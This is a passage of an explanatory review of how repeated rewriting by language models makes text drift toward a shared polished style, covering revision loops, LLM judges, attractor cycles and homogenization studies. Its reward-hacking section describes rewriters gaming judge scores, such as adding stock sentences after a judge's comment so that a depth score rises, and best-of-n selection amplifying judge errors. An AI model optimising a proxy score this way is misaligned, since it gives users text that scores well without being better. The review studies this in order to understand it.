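# Stylistic Convergence in Text Repeatedly Rewritten by Language Models

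## Revision loops, judges and scores

Many people ask a language model to revise a text more than once. When a model keeps rewriting its own output, the text tends to move toward a recognisable style. It gets longer or more elaborate, reads more smoothly, sounds more confident and uses more familiar phrases. Stylistic drift is a change in style that keeps the same direction from one revision to the next, or from one text to another.

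Automatic graders often reward the same features that text drifts toward when language models rewrite it repeatedly. These rewards may cause the drift in some ways of revising but cannot in others, and telling them apart requires a precise description of how repeated revision works.

### The loop as a rule

A revision loop is any procedure in which each version of a text is the input for the next. One pass through it is a round. Write x for the task (say, a cover letter for a particular job), vₜ for the version after t rounds and fₜ for the feedback on that version. The loop then follows one rule:

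vₜ₊₁ = R(x, vₜ, fₜ)

R is the rewriter, the language model that produces the next version. A person or the model can write the draft v₀. The model's weights do not change during the loop, so R stays the same from round to round and only its input text changes. Most models generate text with some randomness, so two runs from the same draft can produce different final versions.

Loops differ in where the feedback comes from and whether a new version always replaces the old one. In a bare loop, the feedback fₜ is empty. A user or a script sends "rewrite this" with the current version, and nobody measures anything. In a self-feedback loop, the rewriter comments on the current version vₜ and then revises it using those comments.

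A revision loop can separate the roles of rewriter and judge. The judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. In this kind of loop it also writes comments, which the rewriter receives as fₜ. One model can fill both roles. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each did so, with different instructions for each role, and edited college application essays for five rounds. Each new round revised the latest version, whether or not its score had risen.

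A selection loop adds a step in which a judge compares the rewriter's candidate with vₜ and the loop keeps the winner. Best-of-n, a related one-round method, draws n drafts and returns the one with the top score. If the judge always gives the same text the same score, the selection step alone keeps a chart of the loop's scores from falling between rounds, whatever happens to the text.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the self-feedback loop its present form. Earlier systems for revising text mostly needed a specially trained model, or a scoring model built on expensive human ratings. Self-Refine uses one off-the-shelf model with separate prompts for drafting, commenting and revising. Each prompt includes a few worked examples, which steer the model toward comments that name a particular phrase and propose a particular change. The revision prompt also contains all earlier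 versions and comments, so in practice R receives the whole history. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the comments contain a signal to stop. Madaan and colleagues reported gains on most of the seven tasks they tried. They also ran some tasks without the comments, which turns the method into a bare loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits Self-Refine and a method called Reflexion with establishing the routine of generating, critiquing and revising.

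The paper opens with a person who writes "Send me the data ASAP" in an email, then changes it to "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest convenience?" Most people would call the revision an improvement, though it is eight words longer and ends in a stock phrase.

### Judges and their two formats

A loop can improve a text only relative to some standard. Chen and colleagues include this in their definition of self-improvement, and they distinguish verifiers, such as proof checkers, which guarantee correctness, from judges, which do not. Most prose has no verifier. The natural standard is ratings from human readers, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference text, but an open-ended question has no single reference.

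Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether a language model could replace human readers in judging chatbot answers. They asked six chatbots 80 two-part questions, collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 readers, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers. GPT-4 agreed with a reader 85% of the time when neither called a tie, and two readers agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting.

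That result did a lot to make judges credible, and it deserves its reputation. But agreement depended on how far apart the chatbots were, ranging from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A revision loop involves the harder, closely matched kind of comparison, since two successive versions of one text usually have more in common than answers from two different chatbots.

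Judges work in two main formats. In the score format, the judge rates one text, typically from 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, it compares two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Scoring six chatbots takes six judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes fifteen. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a single score may miss small differences and may shift with a different judge model. Pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the texts. When GPT-4 compared two similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, its verdict stayed the same after their positions were swapped in only 65% of cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only when both verdicts matched.

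A judge can also give identical text different scores. Pan and colleagues print a sample run that revises an applicant's essay about learning to lead a choral speaking team. The third revision repeats the second word for word, yet the judge lowered the mark for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8. This is only one essay, and the judge's context included the earlier exchange, but a gain of a point or two in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

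The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Both of Zheng and colleagues' standard prompts list depth, creativity and level of detail among the things to consider, but only the pairwise prompt adds that length should not influence the verdict. The score prompt therefore gives a judge an explicit reason to reward detail and no warning about length. Experiments would be needed to show how much such features change a score.

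Tests of newer models have not settled whether judges should score answers or choose between two. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which tested Romanian question answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 86% agreement with human judgments when it scored the faithfulness of answers from 0 to 10, and 90% when it chose the more relevant of two answers. Because the two tasks measured different qualities, these figures don't show which format is better. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse on faithfulness, at 82%.

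### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is optimising a measure until it no longer reflects what it is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting reward. In one well-known case, a program steering a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles picking up bonus items instead of racing. Outside computing, the same pattern is called Goodhart's law.

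*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure as hackable if there are two options that it ranks in the opposite order to the true goal. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point, but the measure counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the measure and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and has a true value of 2. In a revision loop, the options are versions of a text, the measure is the judge's score, and the goal is what readers would say under the same criteria. The judge is hackable if it and the readers rank even one pair of versions in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the full range of possible behaviours (including random mixtures), a measure is unhackable only if it ranks everything as the goal does or if one of the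 two rates all options equally. A language-model judge is therefore almost certainly hackable in principle, and the useful question is whether a given loop finds the flaw.

Writers disagree about how much damage must occur before something counts as reward hacking. Pan and colleagues count any significant gap between the judge's scores and the readers' scores. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is stricter and requires the optimised system to be worse, by the true standard, than the one it started from. If an essay's score rises from 6 to 9 with the judge but stays at 6 with readers, only Pan and colleagues' definition would count it as reward hacking. Their wider definition suits revision loops better, because the person running one wants to know whether a higher score means a better text. A high score alone does not prove reward hacking, though. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score,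 Losing Sight of the Task*, a judge that added two points to every text would still pick the same winner each time.

In the boat's case, training changed the program. A revision loop changes no weights, but it can still hack under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which counts any search that tends to move toward higher measured reward as "optimising". According to Wahi, the effects of that search can appear in the weights, in the choice among outputs, or in text that the model reads.

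Selecting among a model's outputs can amplify a judge's errors without changing the model. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a trick that the judge overrates and always ranks first. A user who takes a single draft gets the trick 1% of the time, while a user who draws sixteen and keeps the winner gets it about 15% of the time. Experiments show this too. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n selection with up to 48 answers per exam question kept raising the score from an automatic scorer while the share of correct answers fell.

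Written feedback puts pressure on the rewriter by a different route, as the choral speaking essay shows. After the first revision, the judge asked for deeper reflection on the wider meaning of the experience. The rewriter left the body nearly untouched and added two sentences at the end about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The depth score rose from 7 to 9. The essay had already made its point that a leader should inspire and not force, and readers can decide whether the new ending deepens it. The rewriter learned from the comment what the judge would reward and added it, and the next round started from that version.

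Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, and it still occurs in stronger models. *COBALT* (2026) used faulty tests as feedback in its coding experiments, and in a considerable number of cases they misled even the latest models tested.

None of this can happen in a bare loop, which has no score and no comments. If a text still drifts in the same direction as it does under a judge, the judge's preferences cannot be the whole cause.

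### An invented example

The two invented examples below show a short paragraph of the kind people paste into a chatbot and a version of it that a revision loop might produce in its third round.

Invented original:

> We moved the returns desk next to the door in March. Late returns then fell from about 40 a week to 30, but the school holidays fell in the same period and may explain some of the drop. Staff like the spot. It is colder.

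Invented third-round version:

> In March, the library relocated its returns desk to a more accessible position beside the main entrance, a simple yet effective change that significantly reduced late returns. Weekly late returns fell from approximately 40 to 30, a 25% decrease, demonstrating how thoughtful design can meaningfully improve the visitor experience. Staff have also responded positively to the new location, underscoring the value of small, well-considered adjustments.

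The text has grown from 45 words to 65. It has lost the hedge about the school holidays and the mention of the cold. "Fell after that" has become "reduced", which turns a sequence of events into cause and effect. The text has also gained "simple yet effective", "thoughtful design" and "underscoring the value", phrases that would fit a report on almost anything.

Some of the changes are improvements by any standard. The grammar is now right, a stranger can tell that the place is a library, and the 25% is correct. The value of other changes depends on the reader. A newsletter editor might like the warmer tone. But the manager of another branch, wondering whether to move her own desk, would find the third-round version less useful than the clumsy original, because she needed to know about the holidays and the cold. A judge that scores clarity, detail and polish could still easily prefer the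 third-round version.

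## What repeated rewriting does to a text when nothing scores it

The invented library paragraph went through three rounds. A bare loop can run for fifty or five hundred, and without feedback its rule shortens to:

vₜ₊₁ = R(x, vₜ)

Here x is just an instruction such as "rephrase this text", and the rewriter sees only the latest version. Each rewrite could take the text a little further from the original, or the text could eventually stop changing.

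### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

A fixed point is a text that the rewriter returns unchanged, so that R(x, v) = v. A cycle is a set of texts that the rewriter turns into one another, always in the same order. In a cycle of two, A becomes B and B becomes A. An attractor is a form, or a small set of forms, toward which repeated rewriting moves texts that started out different. A fixed point or a cycle is an attractor only if other texts end up there too.

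In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had two small open models repeatedly rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue." Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", so it returned to the original sentence every second round. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the "we" in the first round, then alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue" and never returned to the original.

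Both models used greedy decoding, which means that they always output the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Without randomness, a rewriting loop must eventually repeat itself, because there are only so many texts of a given length and each always produces the same rewrite. The interesting question is how soon this happens. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. One text can then lead to many different rewrites, so cycles are only approximate, and researchers need a measure of near-repetition to find them.

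### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a measure in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They took 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs by human writers from ten sources, including Yelp reviews and scientific writing, and ran them through 15 rounds of paraphrasing. They used the sentences for the main comparison of eight models and the paragraphs for follow-up tests. To check a second language, they also used 400 Chinese sentences.

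In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the loop kept the most probable one without any check on quality. Always keeping the most probable of ten should make the loop more repetitive than ordinary use, where a person who presses "rewrite" gets one random draw.

The score compares each version with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) · Σᵢ₌₃ᴹ d(vᵢ, vᵢ₋₂)

M is the number of rounds and d is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, scaled between 0 and 1. With 15 rounds there are 13 comparisons, the earliest between rounds 3 and 1, so the human original is never compared. If every version matches the one two rounds back, τ is 1. Wang and colleagues report an edit distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase, and versions that differed from each other that much would give a τ of about 0.32.

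All the models scored well above that. These are the values for English sentences from Wang and colleagues:

| Rewriter | Two-step periodicity (τ) |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

Model size doesn't explain which models repeated themselves more. The large Llama model repeated itself less than the small one, while Qwen2.5-72B, the biggest in its family, showed a particularly strong cycle in both English and Chinese.

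A high τ can mean either that the text is cycling or that it has stopped changing, because an unchanged text matches the version two rounds back and scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every round with every other. The versions fell into two groups, even-numbered and odd-numbered, and resembled others in their own group, a split that would not appear if the text had stopped changing.

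They then tried other instructions on the paragraphs. Paraphrasing scored 0.80, rewriting in simpler language 0.83, polishing 0.86, translating into Chinese and back 0.87, and switching between informal and formal style 0.65. Polishing is the most relevant to revision, since "Please polish the following text" is close to what people type. After about seven rounds, versions two steps apart hardly differed in any of these tasks.

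If one round of polishing turns text A into B and the next turns B back into A, no consistent standard can count both changes as improvements. If the text has stopped changing, further rounds do nothing for it. In either case, any gains from polishing with a bare instruction have to come early.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to invertibility. Paraphrasing a paraphrase can restore the original wording, and a translation can be translated back, so each version can naturally lead back to the one before it. This explanation fits translation well but polishing less well, because polishing isn't meant to restore the rough version. Switching between formal and informal style is about as reversible as a task can be, yet it had the lowest score of the five tasks.

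### Why the wording settles

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 10 means each token was about as uncertain as a draw from ten equally likely options. Wang and colleagues tracked perplexity in two directions. Forward perplexity measures how predictable a version of the text is from the one before it, and reverse perplexity measures how predictable it is from the one after it.

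As the rounds went on, forward perplexity dropped quickly to a floor. Reverse perplexity started high, so after one round the model could not easily have recovered the previous wording, but it then fell until the two were nearly level. With a plain paraphrasing instruction, GPT-4o-mini's perplexity ended at 1.19, or an average probability of about 84% per token. The ten candidates in each round also became more alike.

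The first round of rewriting turns human wording into model wording, a change that is hard to reverse. Later rounds turn model wording into other model wording, mostly by swapping synonyms, and these changes are as easy to reverse as to make. Similarity to the original's meaning also drops in the first round, then falls only slightly for most models.

These perplexity figures measure how predictable a version is when the model is also given the neighbouring version. An odd phrase that survives from one version to the next is easy to predict because the model only has to copy it, so perplexity can fall without the text filling up with familiar phrases. A low value shows that the loop has settled, but not what style it has settled into.

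The instruction may account for the two-step cycle. "Paraphrase this" asks for wording that differs from the input, so if B is the most likely rewording of A, and A is the most likely rewording of B, the text alternates between them. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave the model the previous version as well as the current one and required the new text to differ from both. The text then cycled among three forms instead of two. They still describe the cause of the falling reverse perplexity as an open problem.

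### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tested whether the cycle depended on a particular model or prompt. The two-step pattern persisted when they drew one of four instructions at random in each round (paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish), and when they alternated between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The perplexity that Llama3-8B computed for the other models' versions also fell over the rounds.

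They conclude that several models tend toward a shared optimum. That is plausible, but four chat models from the same couple of years probably learned from much the same text, so a shared optimum among them is weak evidence about models in general.

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5 made successive versions differ more but left the cycle visible. Beyond that, the output turned to nonsense. Other interventions had more effect:

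| Change to the loop | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| Long instruction demanding varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words around, 5% each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Replacing words with synonyms barely reduced the repetition, which fits the idea that the later rounds consist mostly of synonym swaps. Changing the word order reduced it more. Wang and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing among the sampled candidates. Choosing the least predictable one reduced the repetition but lost some of the meaning. They recommend choosing one at random, which also reduced the repetition and kept more of the meaning. Ordinary users also get a random pick, so the headline scores probably overstate how tightly everyday rewriting cycles.

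Geng and colleagues tested that more directly. They took 450 opening sentences, 150 each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and generated one output per round with no selection. In the longest runs, GPT-4o-mini rephrased each sentence 500 times. Depending on the collection, the average chain of rewrites had produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 104 to 163 after 500. In the last 50 rounds, 66% to 76% of chains were still producing new sentences, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three forms or fewer.

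Part of this apparent contradiction comes from how change was measured. Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by a single character, while Wang and colleagues measured how much text had changed. A sentence with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 versions, and a loop could keep moving among them without making a change a reader would notice. Consistent with this, a typical chain in Geng and colleagues' study kept returning to a core of ten or eleven sentences, and they estimated that it would spend between 62% and 74% of its rounds there in the long run. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred exactly, though individual sentences inside them often did.

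Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Geng and colleagues published in 2026 but largely used models from the same generation. Their newest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, alternated with GPT-4o-mini in chains that mixed new sentences with repeats. Those chains are weak evidence of what a newer model does when it rewrites only its own text.

### Fifty rounds and four measured properties

Recurring sentences show that one text has settled, but not whether texts that began far apart have moved toward the same place, as the definition of an attractor requires. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a design from psychology in which each person in a line retells a story to the next. In place of each person, it used a fresh call to a language model that saw only the previous text.

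They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, covering every combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts, with five repeats of each. The instructions asked for a rephrasing that kept the meaning, a new text inspired by the old one, or a continuation. The starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments, chosen to vary widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of how rude or disrespectful a text is, and positivity was a sentiment score. Difficulty was a readability index based on sentence length and long words, and length was the number of characters.

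For each model, instruction and property, Perez and colleagues drew the straight line that best predicts the value after 50 rounds from the value at the start:

p₅₀ = I + s · p₀

I is the intercept and s the slope. If the same line also describes the following 50 rounds, and the 50 after those, the values form a sequence that settles whenever s lies between −1 and 1. The place where it settles is the value that the line maps to itself. Solving l = I + s·l gives the position of the attractor:

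l = I / (1 − s)

After k blocks of 50 rounds, the property's value is l + sᵏ(p₀ − l), where p₀ is the starting value. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. At a strength of 0, a text keeps its starting distance from l, and at a strength of 1, the starting value has no effect on the final value.

In an invented example where text length has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 80 words, the attractor is at 80 / 0.8 = 100 words and its strength is 0.8. A text that starts at 300 words ends at 80 + 0.2 × 300 = 140, and one that starts at 50 ends at 90, so the gap between them shrinks from 250 words to 50. Fifty further rounds would take them to 108 and 98. The formula can put the attractor at 100 words even if no text in the experiment is that long.

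To check the extrapolation, Perez and colleagues estimated the positions from only the first 10 rounds and compared them with the texts after 50. Judged by eye, they matched well. In tests on Llama3-8B, the results also held with 100 starting texts and with five wordings of each instruction.

The slope indicated convergence for every combination of model, instruction and property, but even a weak attraction produces such a slope, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Under the fitted model, the gap between continuing and rephrasing had a 95% probability of being between 0.22 and 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1 (the 95% credible interval). A continuation keeps none of the old text, so its high figure has little to do with revision. A cleaner test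 asked Llama3-8B for several degrees of change, including "very minor", "moderate" and "radical", and found stronger attraction when the instruction gave more freedom. Length was the exception, perhaps because an instruction to change the content radically does not specify a length.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors, at values close to zero, and those for length were weaker by 0.24 to 0.47. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthened them. Repeated rewriting therefore does not lengthen a text by itself, so if texts grow in a judged loop, the cause must be something else, such as the rewriter, the instruction or the judge.

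One of their chains began with a furious comment from a Vietnam veteran that called its target an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, it was a composed note about ending a friendship with someone who lacked empathy. When the model was instead told to take inspiration from the comment, fifty rounds produced an essay on authentic connections. Both final texts had lost the insults and some of the content. The original, for example, had denied that there was any friendship to end. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of distortion.

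The regression can indicate a strong attractor where there is none. A slope of zero means only that a text's starting value does not help predict its final one. This happens when all texts end at the same value, but also when they end scattered at random, and the formula gives a strength of 1 in both cases. This is a concern for positivity, because the scores of the two Llama3 models split into two clusters over the rounds, and an average line can put the "attractor" in the gap between them, where few texts are. Perez and colleagues also publish the full distributions, which are safer evidence. For toxicity, these show a quick collapse to a narrow peak.

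### The rival reading: chains and priors

Research on how languages evolve offers another way to understand these chains. In iterated learning, each person in a line learns from examples the previous person produced, then produces examples for the next. Learners combine these examples with their existing expectations, called a prior. Because everyone in the line has the same prior, the influence of the starting material fades and the chain ends up reflecting the prior. On this reading, repeated rewriting moves a text toward what the model was already disposed to write.

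The attractor and prior readings are hard to separate because the same fitted line is consistent with both. Suppose that a rewriter has a typical length μ in its prior, and that each new version keeps a share w of the old length and takes the rest from μ. After n rounds, a text with starting length v₀ has length wⁿ·v₀ + (1 − wⁿ)·μ. This is a straight line in v₀, the kind that Perez and colleagues fitted, with slope wⁿ and its fixed point at μ. In the invented example, a slope of 0.2 after 50 rounds would need w to be about 0.97, so each round would close roughly 3% of the gap to μ.

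Perez and colleagues chose not to adopt the iterated learning framework, though they know of it and of two parallel papers that apply it to language models. They argue that iterated learning predicts how a learner's hypothesis about something changes, while they are interested in one measurable trait of a text. They also wanted to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the sense that people do. They treat the attractor as the fixed point of a sequence of numbers, which requires no view about what goes on inside the model.

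That is a reasonable choice, though it replaces an explanation with a description. The prior explanation is testable, because if the end of the chain reflects the model alone, it should not depend on the instruction. However, chains that took inspiration from a text or continued it settled at higher positivity than chains that rephrased it. A defender could answer that the instruction helps set the prior, but then "prior" comes close to meaning wherever the chain ends.

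A further difficulty is that the end of a rephrasing chain still depends on its beginning, since a sentence about senators should not turn into one about a prologue, however often a model rephrases it. Geng and colleagues describe this using Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. A Markov chain settles into one long-run pattern only if it can't get trapped in separate regions and doesn't cycle at a fixed interval. Repeated rewriting may not meet either condition, and a perfect two-step cycle breaks the second. The prior reading fits a property such as toxicity much better than it fits a text's wording.

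Training a model to be an assistant seems to change where a rewriting loop settles. Perez and colleagues compared two assistant models with their "base" versions, which predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. The assistant versions settled on shorter, more difficult text, but toxicity and positivity hardly differed. Assistant training often includes human ratings of the model's answers, so raters' preferences can influence a loop even when nothing scores the text.

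### Two wordings, one style

When a text alternates forever between two wordings, its wording never converges, but its style has converged if both versions share the same style. If the instructions make the loop alternate between a chatty version and a formal one, the style has not converged either.

Wang and colleagues print in full a paragraph that goes through seven rounds of rewriting. The original is a proud, badly punctuated text about Australia, with "an honest days pay for an honest days work" in its first sentence. From round 1 on, some phrases alternate between two wordings. The odd rounds have "fair compensation", people who "demonstrate their abilities" and "stunning" landscapes, while the even rounds have "fair pay", people who "showcase their talents" and "breathtaking" landscapes.

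All of these could come from the same tourist brochure. The wording alternates between synonyms, but the register never returns to that of the original. A cycle of wording counts here as convergence of style, and most of the convergence took place in the first round. This is convergence within a single text. Each of Wang and colleagues' thousand sentences went through its own cycle, and studies of a single rewrite address more directly whether different texts also come to resemble one another, which is called homogenization.

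The Australian paragraph took on the style of a brochure without getting longer. The original has 123 words and the seventh version has 122. Its main claim also became less assured. The writer had called Australia "the best country in the world". By round 3 it was one of the finest places, and by round 7 it was "truly one of the most remarkable places on Earth".

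## How rewritten texts come to resemble one another

After seven rounds of rewriting, the Australian paragraph read like a tourist brochure, which is stylistic drift in a single text. If a hundred other paragraphs also become formal and lose their contractions, the drift is shared. Neither fact establishes homogenization, which means that the paragraphs have become harder to tell apart. These three claims are easy to confuse because each makes the next seem likely.

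If three texts have 2, 4 and 6 commas per hundred words, a rewriter that adds two commas per hundred words to each produces 4, 6 and 8, so the texts differ in comma use as much as before. A rewriter that moves each text halfway toward 8 produces 5, 6 and 7, which halves the differences between them.

| Text | Original | "Add two" rewriter | "Halfway to eight" rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
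| B | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gap between A and C | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both rewriters move every text in the same direction and raise the average by 2, but only the "halfway" rewriter makes the texts more alike. Texts can also become more alike without a shared drift. If 2, 4 and 6 became 3, 4 and 5, the gaps between them would halve, but the average would still be 4.

Both columns follow the kind of straight line that Perez and colleagues used to locate attractors, with an intercept I and a slope s. The "add two" rewriter has a slope of 1, so it moves texts in parallel and has no attractor. The "halfway" rewriter has a slope of 0.5 and an attractor at 8. Real rewriters also add some scatter that the line doesn't predict, so the spread after rewriting is

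Var(after) = s² · Var(before) + Var(scatter)

An erratic rewriter can therefore pull texts toward a common point and still leave them as different from one another as they were.

Studies of rewriting usually report Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are). By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The "add two" rewriter changes the average by 2, and the standard deviation is 2, so d is 1.0, a large effect even though the texts have not become more alike. Studies of homogenization therefore have to measure the change in spread separately.

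### Three hundred personal stories

Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, measured both. He took 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection of oral histories, written recollections, Reddit posts and anonymous confessions. In March 2026 he had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite every story once under each of three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second only to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

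He then compared each rewrite with its original on 13 markers of style. Under the "improve" prompt, all three models moved all 13 in the same direction. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Marker | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Share of function words ("the", "of", "and") | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Honoré's R, which rises with words used only once | +32.7% | +1.74 |
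| MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Yule's K, which rises with repeated words | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

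Some models changed the stories more than others. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Claude also added about nine sentences per story, while the other two merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer. Since average sentence length also rose, Claude's rewrites must have been longer than the originals.

The agreement across all thirteen markers is weaker evidence than thirteen independent results would be. Three of the vocabulary measures respond to repeated words, so they tend to move together. Van Nuenen also chose the markers from earlier research on style, so they are not a random sample of everything a rewriter might change. Still, three companies trained these models separately, and no marker went up for one model and down for another.

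The rewrites also changed the narrator's stance toward the events. They had fewer clauses about actions and perceptions, fewer connectives such as "because", more abstract nouns and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". GPT-5.4 changed one writer's "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" and tidied her run-on sentences into an orderly account. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues that edits like these also change what a text claims.

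The word "improve" made little difference. With the plain "rewrite" prompt, every marker moved in the same direction as before, and the average effect was slightly larger (1.16 compared with 1.11). This set-up is one round of a loop with no judge, so a judge's preferences can't have caused the drift unless they entered earlier through the models' training.

Rewriting also shrank the differences between stories. Van Nuenen compared the variance of 58 features before and after rewriting. Claude's rewrites had lower variance on 78% of them, Gemini's on 74% and GPT-5.4's on 60%. For Claude, the median reduction in variance was 26%, which is a drop of about 14% in standard deviation. With all 58 features combined, the average distance of a story from the centre of the group fell by 9%. His two-dimensional plot shows the rewrites in a tight cluster, which makes the effect look much larger than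 9%. Longer texts also give steadier measurements, so some of Claude's reduction may come from length alone.

The stories furthest from the models' usual register seem to have moved most, as a slope below 1 would produce. Markers of voice shifted more in Reddit posts than in the written recollections, which were more formal to begin with. Van Nuenen suggests that the models add contractions to formal texts and remove them from informal ones. That would be strong evidence of a common target, but the slight rise he describes for recollections conflicts with the effect size he gives, −0.11.

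He tried to match each rewrite to its original by finding the nearest of the 300 original stories on a set of character-based features. The nearest story was the right one for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for a random guess. Word-based features gave similar results.

Shared drift alone could produce this apparent homogenization. In the comma example, the "add two" rewriter gives text A 4 commas, the same number as original B. Rewritten B likewise matches original C, and only rewritten C is still closest to its own original. One correct match in three is no better than guessing, although the gaps between the texts are unchanged. A fairer test would subtract the average shift before looking for the nearest original. Until someone runs that test, the variance figures are better evidence that the stories drew together.

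### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

In van Nuenen's experiment, asking the models to keep the writer's own style reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but 85% of markers still moved in the same direction as under the "improve" prompt. The exceptions were contractions and sentence length, which moved in the opposite direction for GPT-5.4 and Claude.

The instruction cut the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. His results only partly support this, since the instruction also nearly stopped the loss of contractions and of clauses about action.

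Drift and homogenization can also differ widely in these results. In this table, drift is the average effect size over the 13 markers, and convergence is the effect size of the fall in distance between stories.

| Rewriter | Drift, "improve" | Drift, "preserve voice" | Convergence, "improve" | Convergence, "preserve voice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
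| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Gemini moved the stories more than twice as far as GPT-5.4 did, but drew them together by the same amount. When Claude was told to preserve voice, it moved each story less than it did under the plain "improve" prompt, but made the stories more alike. Their average distance from the centre fell by 16%, compared with 9% under the plain prompt.

One of Claude's rewrites suggests a possible reason. A narrator noticed that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash", sent a message to check on them, and felt happy afterwards. Claude, asked to preserve the author's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and "Maybe especially strangers." The narrator had written more plainly that they became worried because they love to keep everyone around them happy, "including strangers". If a model has learned only one style of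 heartfelt personal writing, asking it to preserve an author's voice may make every narrator sound the same. This is speculation, as van Nuenen says of his own similar explanation, and the other two models showed no such jump.

Editing by hand reduces this convergence but does not remove it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants revised drafts that a language model had written and also wrote texts unaided. Their revisions restored some individual variety, but a person's revised text was still closer in style to other people's revised texts than to that person's own unaided writing (an effect size of 1.14). Personalised suggestions may do better. According to *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), they often kept a writer's register, while generic suggestions for cover letters used phrases such as "leveraging expertise" and "innovative mindset". Personalisation affected how well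 the suggestions fitted the draft more than it affected the perceived quality of the result.

### More varied words, more similar texts

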